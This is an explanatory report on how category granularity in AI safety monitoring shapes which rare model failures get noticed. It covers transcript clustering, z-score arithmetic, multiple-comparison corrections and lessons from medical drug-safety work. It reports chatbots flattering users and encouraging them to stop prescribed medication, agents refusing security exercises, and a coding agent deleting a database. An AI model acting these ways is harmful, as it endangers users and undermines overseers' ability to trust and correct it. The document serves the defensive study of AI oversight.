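# How taxonomy granularity decides which AI failures get noticed

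## From a model's failure to a safety team's attention

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep records of what those models do, and safety teams search the records for behaviour that could hurt someone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how people use Claude, reports that users send millions of messages a day. Nobody can read all the records, so safety teams mostly look at categories, such as groups of similar conversations, headings in an audit, or codes in a database of accidents.

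A taxonomy is a set of named categories to which people or programs assign cases, often in levels from broad to narrow. Its granularity is how finely it divides those cases. A rare failure can go unnoticed in a broad category that also contains thousands of harmless cases. It can also go unnoticed in a very fine taxonomy if its cases are spread across so many categories that each contains only a few. How often either happens is an empirical question, and people notice some failures without categorizing them.

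Suppose a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations in a week, and in 40 of them, or one in 2,500, it encourages the user to stop taking prescribed medicine. At two minutes each, reading all 100,000 conversations would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. People have reported real chatbots encouraging users to stop their medicine. In Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* (2025), a woman said that her sister, who had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her the diagnosis was wrong.

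### From the conversation to the screen

In one of the forty, a user writes that her blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy. After a few exchanges, the model replies that she knows her own body best and could stop taking the tablets for two weeks to see how she feels.

The company's servers save the exchange as a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one run of a model, including its outputs, reasoning and tool calls, such as running a search or executing code. Engineers also call this a "trace" or "trajectory". A transcript can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent announces a reservation at the end of the transcript, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The blood-pressure transcript ends with advice and doesn't show whether the woman followed it.

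The other thirty-nine transcripts involve different drugs and different wording. Some start from a question about side effects, others from a diet plan or a household budget, and one from a short story whose hero takes the same pills as the user. They share a failure mode, which *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) defines as a recurring way in which a system's run departs from its intended outcome. The failure mode has no name yet, because nobody knows about it.

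Next, a language model summarizes each transcript by answering a question written beforehand, such as "what task is the user working on?" Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls each such question a facet. More generally, a facet is the single feature someone uses to sort transcripts. Later steps use the answer in place of the conversation. For the woman with the tablets, the answer might be "asks about dizziness from blood-pressure medication", which is accurate but omits what a safety team would want to know. A question about the assistant's conduct might have captured that information.

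An algorithm then groups the summaries, without a person setting the boundaries. It converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Transcripts whose summaries have similar numbers form a cluster. Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, works this way. The woman's transcript ends up with those of other people who asked about dizziness, most of whom presumably got sensible answers.

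A new cluster is a set of transcripts without a label, so a second model, the labelling model, reads a sample of them and writes one, consisting of a title and a short description. A typical title would be "Explain side effects of heart and blood-pressure medicines". When there are thousands of clusters, the labelling model also sorts them under broader titles, which produces a taxonomy with levels. A category that contains narrower ones is a parent, and a category with none beneath it is a leaf. The side-effects cluster might be a leaf under a parent called "Answer health questions".

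The program counts the conversations in each leaf and adds them up for each parent. These counts are easy to misread. A count of 900 for the side-effects leaf means that 900 conversations were about side effects, whatever the model told the people in them. The program has no separate count of conversations in which the chatbot talked someone out of their medicine, because no category matches that description.

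An analyst then sees the results on a screen as cluster titles and sizes, perhaps with colours for a second facet such as how often the model refused a request. When researchers use Anthropic's tool, it protects privacy by dropping, before this step, every cluster that falls below an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of conversations or accounts.

Finally, a person scans the titles, quite possibly hundreds of them, and picks a few to look into. The same transcript could appear under "Explain side effects of heart and blood-pressure medicines", which is easy to skip, or "Encourage users to stop prescribed medication", which almost anyone would click. Until somebody clicks, nobody at the company has read what the chatbot told the woman.

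### Where the categories come from

In the chain above, the categories came from the data. A safety team could also have fixed them in advance, which is called a top-down taxonomy. It might write a form with the boxes "medical advice", "self-harm", "illegal activity" and "none of these", and have a model tick one box for every conversation. The boxes stay the same every week, so the counts are comparable over time, but somebody has to think of the boxes first. A team that had never imagined a chatbot talking people out of taking their medication would have no box for it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that standard tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) also depend on knowing what to look for.

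A bottom-up taxonomy starts from the cases. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes how to build one by hand. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 transcripts, writes free-form notes on what went wrong in each, then sorts the notes into groups of similar failures and counts each group. A reader who came across two of the forty cases would write something like "told user to quit tablets" twice, and those notes would form a category. But the reader might not come across them. Automated clustering avoids this problem by covering every transcript in the sample, though it groups them by whatever makes their summaries alike, which may not be the error.

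Top-down and bottom-up approaches can overlap. Anthropic's tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions and clusters the answers to open-ended ones. A taxonomy built bottom-up can also be applied top-down. Cemri and colleagues discuss MAST, a catalogue of fourteen failure modes that researchers distilled from hundreds of transcripts of AI agents working in teams (an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in steps). Anyone who applies MAST to a new system is using it top-down. Cemri and colleagues argue that no such catalogue can be complete, because some failures belong to roles that don't exist until someone builds a particular system.

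In practice, people often alternate between reading transcripts and defining categories. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a case where agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security exercises. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts by hand and saw agents refusing to continue. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a model sort the transcripts into them. They also recommend including a residual category, "other", for cases nobody foresaw, which helps only if somebody reads the transcripts placed in it.

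### What it means to notice

In this report, a safety team has noticed a failure when someone has a reason to open the underlying cases. Tamkin and colleagues report that when a safety run at Anthropic turned up a suspicious cluster, a small number of authorised staff read the conversations in it.

This is a low bar, because the team needn't know how common the failure is or what causes it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a few confirmed cases may be enough for safety monitoring. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. The event is rare and a person can easily check whether it happened, so a false alarm does little harm and the priority is to avoid missing a case. The medication failure is similarly easy to check, since a doctor who opened just one of the forty transcripts would see the problem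 within a minute.

Recording and counting the forty conversations don't give anyone a reason to look at them. The servers record all forty as they happen, and the program counts them among the 100,000 and within whatever clusters they fell into.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists several user reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the standard tests looked good before launch and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so the company had no measurement to consider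 alongside their concerns, and it went ahead. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started to restore the old version.

People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. The testers' unease was still reason to look more closely, but OpenAI released the model anyway. A problem can also disappear without being noticed. If a company retrains its model for an unrelated reason, the forty conversations a week may drop to none without anyone learning that there was a problem.

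### Who does the looking

Safety teams meet categories in three main settings, and the chain runs a little differently in each.

Transcript clustering is done mostly by developers, because they hold the transcripts. Their trust and safety staff, who enforce the rules on use, can go from a cluster to the conversations in it. Outsiders generally can't, even when they have good reason to. In a pilot that Anthropic ran that spring (Anthropic, 2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations. They received categories and percentages but never saw a conversation. If a cluster's title suggests a breach of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its own Safeguards team.

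In an output audit, the auditor puts prepared questions to a model, or collects a sample of its answers, and judges the results under a set of headings. Academics, consumer groups and independent testing bodies all run such audits. Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him* describes a study from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York that tested ChatGPT Health, a medical version of the chatbot, on cases of differing severity. One person can also run an audit. For STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Ellen Hengesbach of the consumer group PIRG posed as a patient on antidepressants and talked to a "Therapist" character on the platform Character.AI. The character eventually encouraged her to taper off the drug against her psychiatrist's advice. Auditors can read every answer they collect, but people who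 read only the published table have to rely on its headings.

Incident databases, such as the public AI Incident Database, collect events rather than transcripts. In that database, an AI incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that other definitions are narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the European Union's AI Act both require that harm has occurred. If the woman with the tablets stopped taking them for two weeks and came to no harm, her case might count as a near harm in the database, but it would not meet the OECD's or the AI Act's definition.

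Someone would also have to report the failure. Entries usually begin with a news story or a court filing, which can take a long time to appear. In one AI Incident Database (2026) record, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a Florida pastor from going to hospital. He was admitted with blood clots in his lungs in July 2025, and the editors created the entry more than a year later, after he had sued.

According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database's founders intended it mainly for company product managers, risk officers and engineers. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a wider group, from government safety institutes, civil society groups, companies and universities, who wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. To answer that for the medication failure, an analyst would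 first have to find the cases. The database includes the Futurism story about the woman who gave up her schizophrenia medication, but under an incident whose title refers to delusional thinking and doesn't mention medicine.

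## Granularity and the arithmetic of rare failures

Narrower headings might not make the Futurism story easier to find in the AI Incident Database, since they could all describe kinds of delusion. Granularity is one of several properties that affect what people find in a taxonomy, and it's easy to blame it for problems the others cause.

### What makes one taxonomy finer than another

One taxonomy is finer than another if it divides the same cases further, so that each of its categories lies wholly inside a category of the coarser one. For example, a taxonomy becomes finer if it splits "questions about medicines" into narrower categories such as "questions about antidepressants" and "questions about blood-pressure drugs". Some taxonomies can't be ranked this way. Sorting conversations into fifty languages produces more categories than sorting them into ten topics, but neither taxonomy is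 finer, because people discuss every topic in many languages. When people call a single taxonomy fine-grained, they usually mean that it has many small categories.

In *A Theory of Granular Partitions* (2003), the philosophers Bittner and Smith treat lists, maps and classifications as grids of labelled cells. They call a grid granular because it can pick out an object without picking out the object's parts. Whoever draws the grid emphasizes some features and "traces over" the rest. A category called "side effects of heart medicines", for example, shows what the user asked about but not what the chatbot advised.

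A taxonomy's coverage, meaning whether it has any category for a case, is separate from its granularity. Bittner and Smith give the example of a tax office, which wants every taxpayer in some category and doesn't much mind if a few categories are empty. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts the individual steps AI agents take. Its coverage depends on how the user defines the categories. Clustering by similarity assigns every step to its nearest cluster, but categories defined by text patterns leave out any step that matches no pattern, and splitting those categories further wouldn't capture the missing steps.

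The facet, the feature by which someone sorts, matters separately from granularity. A team could split "side effects of medicines" by drug, then by dose, then by the patient's age, and the smaller categories would still separate good advice from bad only by accident. A taxonomy of the assistant's conduct might separate the two with only ten categories.

Exclusivity concerns whether a case can have two labels. Bittner and Smith let two categories overlap only when one contains the other. Their example of a bad grid is a traffic tally with one box for red cars and another for Chevrolets, which counts a red Chevrolet twice. Multiple labels can still be useful. *CritICL* (2026), a method for improving how language models solve maths problems, uses a model to attach up to five failure labels to each wrong answer. The category counts then no longer add up to the number of cases.

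### Why categories might decide what people notice

The claim that granularity decides which AI failures get noticed rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Reviewers look at categories rather than at individual transcripts.
2. They open a category when its name, or its rate of suspicious cases, stands out.
3. Whether a rare failure makes a category stand out depends on what else is in the category.
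4. So the choice of categories decides which rare failures get noticed.

But reviewers also look at individual transcripts. Anthropic runs classifiers that flag single conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a lone example of extreme misuse. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking transcripts by signs that need no taxonomy, such as a tool error or a success reached in suspiciously few steps. Users also complain, and those who reported GPT-4o's flattery didn't need a category for it. Complaints could miss the failure in the medication example, though, because a user who wanted to stop taking her tablets may be happy that the chatbot agreed.

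Whether single flags are enough depends mostly on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector scans the 100,000 weekly conversations from before and flags all 40 that contain the medication failure, along with 5% of the harmless ones. The team gets 5,038 flags, of which about one in 126 is real. At two minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours, or about a week's work for four people. If the detector flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, the team would get about 50 flags and could read them all in under two hours, without needing categories. The argument for categories therefore applies to failures for which nobody has a precise detector, including most failures that nobody has thought of yet.

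There is good evidence that reviewers use rates and names to choose which clusters to open. Tamkin and colleagues compared flag rates across clusters and found, for instance, that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content. They also describe a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, so staff could see the coordinated abuse only once the conversations were grouped.

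A reviewer could instead read a few transcripts from every category, however dull it looks. Dar gives similar instructions to an AI agent building a taxonomy: it should read samples from the edge of each cluster as well as the centre, because bad mixing is visible at the edge. Whether a category gets read then depends less on whether it stands out, but its size still matters. Fifty random transcripts from a category of 1,000 that contains all 40 failures will include at least one failure about 87% of the time. For a category of 10,000 with the same 40 failures, the figure is 18%.

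### Dilution and scattering

Suppose the team looks for categories that stand out by comparing the number of flags in each with the number it would expect from false flags alone. Let a category hold n conversations, m of them true cases, and let p be the detector's false-flag rate.

With no true cases, the team expects np flags. Each true case produces a certain flag where a harmless conversation would have produced one with probability p, so m true cases add m(1 − p) flags on average. The number of false flags also varies by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives

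z = m√((1 − p)/(np)).

At a false-flag rate of 5%, z is about 4.36 × m/√n, where m is the number of true cases and n is the number of conversations in the category. Doubling the true cases in a category of fixed size therefore doubles z, while adding enough harmless conversations to double the category's size divides z by about 1.4.

A simplified hierarchy might divide the 100,000 conversations into 10 top categories of 10,000 each, 100 middle categories of 1,000, and 1,000 leaves of 100. (Clio's real hierarchies have a few dozen top categories and thousands of leaves, and their sizes vary.) Suppose all 40 failures fall in one middle category, "side effects of medicines", and are spread evenly across its ten leaves, each of which covers a different class of drug.

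In the top category, "health questions", the team expects 500 false flags, give or take 22. The failure adds 38, so z is about 1.7. This is dilution. The category contains every case of the failure, but it also contains thousands of unrelated conversations, whose false flags vary by more than half as much as the failure adds. In the middle category, the same 38 flags are added to an expected 50, give or take 7, and z is about 5.5. Each leaf contains only four of the cases, which add 3.8 flags to an expected 5, give or take 2.2, and z drops back to 1.7. This is scattering, where a taxonomy divides one failure among so many categories that none contains enough cases to reveal it.

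Epidemiologists face the same trade-off. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) notes that when officials combine counts from several regions, noise from the others can hide a large rise in one small region, while counts for very small areas vary too much to show a pattern. *False Discovery Rates to Detect Signals from Incomplete Spatially Aggregated Data* (2019) reports simulations of this dilution on a map. When the researchers coarsened a 64-by-64 grid to 8-by-8, with neighbouring squares correlated, the method they were testing had no power to find a signal except at the largest of the four widths they tried.

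People who build taxonomies of agent behaviour see both errors often enough to have names for them. Dar's agent has instructions to split a "grab-bag" cluster and to merge clusters when one theme has fragmented. The tool for finding fragments compares the average meaning of the text in each cluster. It might merge two clusters about the same blood-pressure drug, but that comparison gives no particular reason to merge clusters for ten drug classes in which the chatbot gave the same bad advice.

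### The price of looking in many places

A z of 1.7 looks mildly suspicious in a single category, because chance alone pushes a harmless category's z above 1.64 only about 5% of the time. But a team that checks 1,000 leaf categories should expect about 50 false alarms every week. About half of the ten leaves that contain the failure would also exceed 1.64, so a reviewer would have to read the transcripts behind some 55 alarms to find the five real ones.

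Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of categories. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, a team that checks 10 categories allows each a 0.5% chance, and one that checks 1,000 allows each a 0.005% chance. If the team tests only for unusually high flag rates, the cut-offs for z are about 2.6 for the 10 top categories, 3.3 for the 100 middle ones and 3.9 for the 1,000 leaves. The failure's z-scores at those levels are 1.7, 5.5 and 1.7, so the team would detect it only at the middle level.

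These are average scores, and the actual scores vary by chance from week to week. The top category would cross its cut-off about one week in five, and the middle category almost every week. If the failure continues at the same rate, pooling several weeks of data multiplies z by the square root of the number of weeks, which takes the top category past its cut-off after three weeks and the leaves after about five. A badly chosen level may therefore delay detection of a persistent failure by a month rather than prevent it. A month is still a long time to give bad medical advice, and pooling doesn't help detect a failure that lasts only a week.

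Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that false alarms are a serious problem in practice. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested methods in which one AI model proposes patterns in another's behaviour and checks them by querying it. Without correction, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, ranged from 40% to 95%. A statistical filter brought the rate down to about the 10% target, but on average it made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues then improved on the filter with a method that corrects for the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand.

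Limiting the false discovery rate is a looser standard than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. The looser standard often makes more sense for safety review. Kirgis and colleagues argued that false alarms do little harm when a failure is easy to check, and a team with enough staff might be willing to open 55 leaves to find five real failures. Its cut-off then depends on how many leaves its staff have time to read.

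The normal approximation behind these cut-offs is rough for leaves. A leaf with 5 expected false flags can get many more than 5 but never fewer than 0, so its distribution has a long upper tail. The formula puts the leaf cut-off at 14 flags, but an exact binomial calculation shows that a harmless leaf reaches 14 about nine times as often as the correction intends, and that the cut-off should be 16. The higher cut-off makes failures scattered across leaves slightly harder to detect than the formula suggests, since each affected leaf averages fewer than 9 flags.

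The approximation is fine at the top level, but small errors in the baseline matter there because the failure raises the flag rate by only 0.38 percentage points. If the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless health conversations rather than 5%, that adds 50 flags, more than the failure does. Such differences occur in practice. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers were too quick to flag job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A team would do better to compare each category with its own past than with an overall average. The formula also treats conversations as independent, so one user who repeats a harmless but suspicious-looking request thirty times can set off a false alarm.

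### No level is best for every failure

The failure stood out most at the middle level because it happened to fill one middle category. If the chatbot instead gives the bad advice about only one class of drug, all 40 cases fall in a single leaf, which then has about 43 flags where the team expects 5, and z is about 17. The table also includes a smaller failure confined to a single leaf and a larger one spread evenly across a top category.

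| Failure | z at the top | z in the middle | z in a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, spread over ten leaves of one middle category | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 cases, all in one leaf | 1.7 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| 15 cases, all in one leaf | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 70 cases, spread through one top category | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cut-off | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The 15 cases are detectable only at the leaves, and the 70 only at the top level. When someone splits a category into k equal parts, a part that receives every case has a z √k times higher than the whole category's. If the cases spread evenly, each part's z is lower by the same factor. A part has a higher z than the whole if it receives more than 1/√k of the cases, which for ten parts is about 32%. So a finer taxonomy helps with a given failure when the new divisions at least loosely follow that failure's boundaries.

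An algorithm may not produce those divisions. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) clustered images to find subgroups on which a classifier did badly. Such subgroups matter in medicine, where a model can do well on average and still classify a rare, dangerous kind of lesion as benign. Standard clustering methods, including the k-means algorithm that Clio uses, often missed small clusters even when they were well separated from the rest. Increasing the number of clusters helped, but setting it too high produced spurious clusters and made the estimates unstable.

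Some experiments suggest that granularity matters less than the arithmetic implies. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system for finding the weaknesses of language models, grouped the same failures under several clustering settings. The researchers then took pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting and scored how consistently they stayed together under the others. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model, and the paper concludes that the dominant failure modes are stable. That seems right for common failures. But the test is weak evidence about the forty conversations, because it included no harmless cases to dilute the failures, and the score left out any failure that the algorithm always set aside as noise.

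Two other papers varied the taxonomy and measured how well AI systems then did on a task. *CritICL* uses failure categories to choose which worked examples a model sees before it attempts a maths problem. Average accuracy was 58.7% with 8 categories, 59.9% with 20 and 59.3% with 45. The paper's explanation is that broad categories lose detail and narrow ones leave too few examples in each. But the differences are small, and two of the four tests were so short that their margins of error, reported elsewhere in the paper, run to several points. Cemri and colleagues compared their full taxonomy of agent failures with a flat list of codes. The full version scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. Both experiments tested whether categories help a model do better at a task, where a slightly wrong category still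 supplies a somewhat useful example. A reviewer looking for a rare failure has less room for error, because they will miss it if they don't open the category that contains it.

### Testing every level at once

If no single level is best, a team can avoid choosing one. Drug-safety researchers already do this with tree-based scan statistics, which the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use routinely. Russo, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes*, explain the method. Analysts start from a hierarchy of diagnoses, from broad groups such as circulatory disease down to very specific codes. At every node, broad or narrow, they compare the number of events observed among patients on a drug, O, with the number expected, E. A common score is

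T = E − O + O × ln(O/E).

Applied to flags instead of diagnoses, the method gives the first failure in the table a score of about 1.4 at the top, 11.7 in the middle and 1.2 in a leaf. The analysts then simulate the data many times with no real effect anywhere and record the highest score in the tree each time. They raise an alert for a node if fewer than 5% of these highest scores exceed the node's real score. The simulation builds each parent from its leaves, so it accounts for the overlap between levels.

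Even with a crude Bonferroni correction, testing all 1,110 categories in the example raises the cut-off only slightly above the one for the leaves alone, to about 3.9. The team would catch the first three failures in the table without knowing in advance which level to check. It would miss the fourth, whose score of 3.1 was high enough when the team tested only ten categories.

Another approach tests the broadest groups first. *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (2018) describes a procedure in which analysts correct only for the number of groups at each depth, so the threshold for broad groups is lower, and look inside a group only if it passes. This suits signals that are still detectable after aggregation. Applied to the flag counts here, it would miss the first three rows of the table, because each scores below 2.6 at the top level and the search would stop there.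 A person who clicks only on the top categories that look worrying follows much the same procedure.

Scanning the whole tree can also miss changes that cancel out. If a drug raises the risk of one outcome and lowers the risk of a neighbouring one by the same amount, the parent category shows no change. Russo and colleagues set this case aside and consider it unlikely for many diseases. It may be more likely for chatbots, since an update could easily make a model's advice worse on one class of drug and better on another.

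So "decides" is too strong a word if granularity means only the level at which someone reads a taxonomy. A team with a hierarchy and a detector can test every level, which requires little more than testing the narrowest alone. But it can't test a grouping that the hierarchy doesn't contain. In the original example, the forty conversations began with different topics. If they fell evenly across the ten top categories, z would be less than 0.2 in each. Even for all 100,000 conversations together, it would be only about 0.6. No node in a tree of users' tasks would isolate the failure, and splitting or merging nodes within that tree wouldn't create one that did.

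## What medicine has measured about broad and narrow categories

The forty conversations and the flag rates behind the z-scores are invented, but medical researchers have measured both errors on real data. Radiologists have found dangerous cases hidden under a broad diagnostic label, and drug-safety specialists have tested whether a very detailed dictionary of side effects delays the discovery of new ones.

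### A good average over a bad subgroup

Developers train image classifiers on labelled X-rays, and one label often covers conditions that look quite different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes tumours at the centre of the lung and tumours near its edge. A model can do badly on one of these unlabelled subgroups while its average over the whole labelled group looks good. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

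Their most serious example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured the AUC (area under the curve) of an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For pneumothorax the AUC was 0.87, close to the figure the original developers of this kind of model had published.

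A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) it had missed were in X-rays without a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat the condition, so a patient who has one is already diagnosed and usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. When the radiologist labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, apparently because the model had partly learned to recognise the tube.

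The overall score looked good because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. A hospital that bought the model because of that score would be relying mainly on its performance on patients whose doctors had already found the pneumothorax. A weighted average of the two subgroup scores would be about 0.91, not the reported 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is small compared with the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

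In the second example, on hip fractures, the subgroups were rarer and the overall performance was even better. A model tested at the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity (the share of real fractures it caught) of 98.1% across 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was only 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle. The model missed about twelve fractures, and about seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. These numbers are small, but both differences in sensitivity were statistically significant.

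### Three ways to find the bad subgroup

The hip figures came from a method that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. An expert lists the subgroups that might matter and labels the test cases by subgroup, much as a safety team writes a top-down taxonomy. The method gives exact figures for the listed subgroups but none for any the expert left out. A new treatment can also make the list obsolete by changing what the images look like.

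The radiologist found the chest drains by error auditing, which means looking through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. This takes less work than labelling everything, and nobody has to think of the subgroup beforehand. But the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and may miss it if the subgroup is so rare that only a couple of its cases are among the mistakes.

The last method was clustering the images under each label by running the k-means algorithm on the classifier's internal representation of them. The researchers tried between two and five clusters and looked for a pair with very different error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so anyone who looked through both clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

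On a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", clustering revealed almost nothing about which abnormalities the classifier handled badly. The classifier's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images that showed metal hardware, such as screws, and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Yet hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%. The researchers had tuned the clustering only roughly and thought that better settings would help.

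Later work has explained some of these misses. Dunnmon, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also worked with Sohoni on the experiments in which standard clustering lost small subgroups. By 2026, researchers had extended the search to language models, as in the Google DeepMind experiments. Candidate patterns are easy to generate with a model, but the false discoveries in those experiments suggest that someone still has to do a lot of checking.

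### A dictionary with 24,000 side effects

Drug-safety specialists have the opposite problem. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, the patient, a doctor or a company may report it to a regulator. People describe the same complaint in many ways, so staff translate each description into a standard term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "L hip pain" and "painful right hip", which both become "Pain in hip".

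MedDRA has five levels, with 27 classes at the top, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* follows one branch from the system organ class "hepatobiliary disorders" to the high level group term "hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders", then the high level term "hepatic viral infections", then the preferred term "hepatitis B". The fifth and lowest level contains even more specific wordings. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* (Große-Michaelis, Proestel and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 24,000 preferred terms.

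People who code reports want many terms so that they can record exactly what happened, while people who look for new harms need to see similar events together. *A case report* (Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent, 2008) describes this conflict and gives the example of WHO-ART, an older World Health Organization terminology that poorly served those looking for new harms. In WHO-ART, the top classes held 58 terms on average, and the groups below them held only four. About two-thirds of the preferred terms had no middle-level group, so an analyst had to choose between very broad categories and very narrow ones.

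MedDRA's fine terms can scatter one complaint across several categories. If two patients have trouble falling asleep, one doctor might write "insomnia" and another "trouble falling asleep". Proestel and colleagues explain that the first would probably become "Insomnia" and the second "Initial insomnia", so a table of preferred terms would understate how common insomnia was. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" are even further apart, in three different system organ classes. In 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to group such terms to avoid "diluting or obscuring the true effect".

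### Is the event reported more often than expected?

Regulators look for disproportionality, which means that an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. If they ranked side effects by number of reports, popular drugs and common complaints would always come top. Here is an invented example for a database of 100,000 reports.

| | Insomnia | No insomnia | Total |
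|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

Insomnia appears in 2% of the drug's reports and 1% of the others, so the proportional reporting ratio is 2. With only ten reports, that could be chance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes the common precaution of using the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval here runs from about 1.1 to 3.7. Its lower end is above 1, so the pair would qualify for a closer look.

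If coders had divided the insomnia reports evenly among five preferred terms, each term would have 2 reports for the drug and 199 for the others. Scattering the reports this way would leave the ratio at 2, but the interval would stretch from 0.5 to 8. That is too uncertain to act on, so none of the five terms would qualify. An analyst could instead count a broad class of psychiatric complaints that appears in 10% of other drugs' reports. If the drug were ordinary in every respect except insomnia, it would have 55 reports in that class where 50 would be normal. The other complaints would dilute the excess of insomnia and pull the ratio towards 1, leaving it at 1.1 with an interval from 0.9 to 1.4.

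### Do broader groups find harms sooner?

The numbers in that example were chosen to favour a middle level. Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) compared the levels on real reports in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*. They ran three detection algorithms on FDA data from 2001 to 2005 for 26 drugs. They used preferred terms first, then high level terms, and then Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are ready-made lists of terms related to one medical condition.

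They focused on hits for events that were missing from a drug's prescribing information at FDA approval but had some published evidence behind them. For all three algorithms, these hits made up the smallest share of results with preferred terms, a larger share with high level terms and the largest share with the standard queries. Hits from the broader groups were vaguer, though, and a reviewer had to open each group to see which term was responsible.

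This result supports grouping, but perhaps less than it first seems to. A broad group has more ways to match something in the literature, so part of the improvement may come from breadth alone. Pearson and colleagues measured the share of good hits, but a safety team may care more about how soon it gets the first good hit.

PROTECT, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2015, tested whether standard groups would have revealed harms that regulators already knew about earlier than preferred terms did. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *PROTECT summary final report* (2017) reports that neither high level terms nor standard queries brought any overall benefit. Grouping only terms with closely related clinical meanings saved some time, but the gain was "relatively minor".

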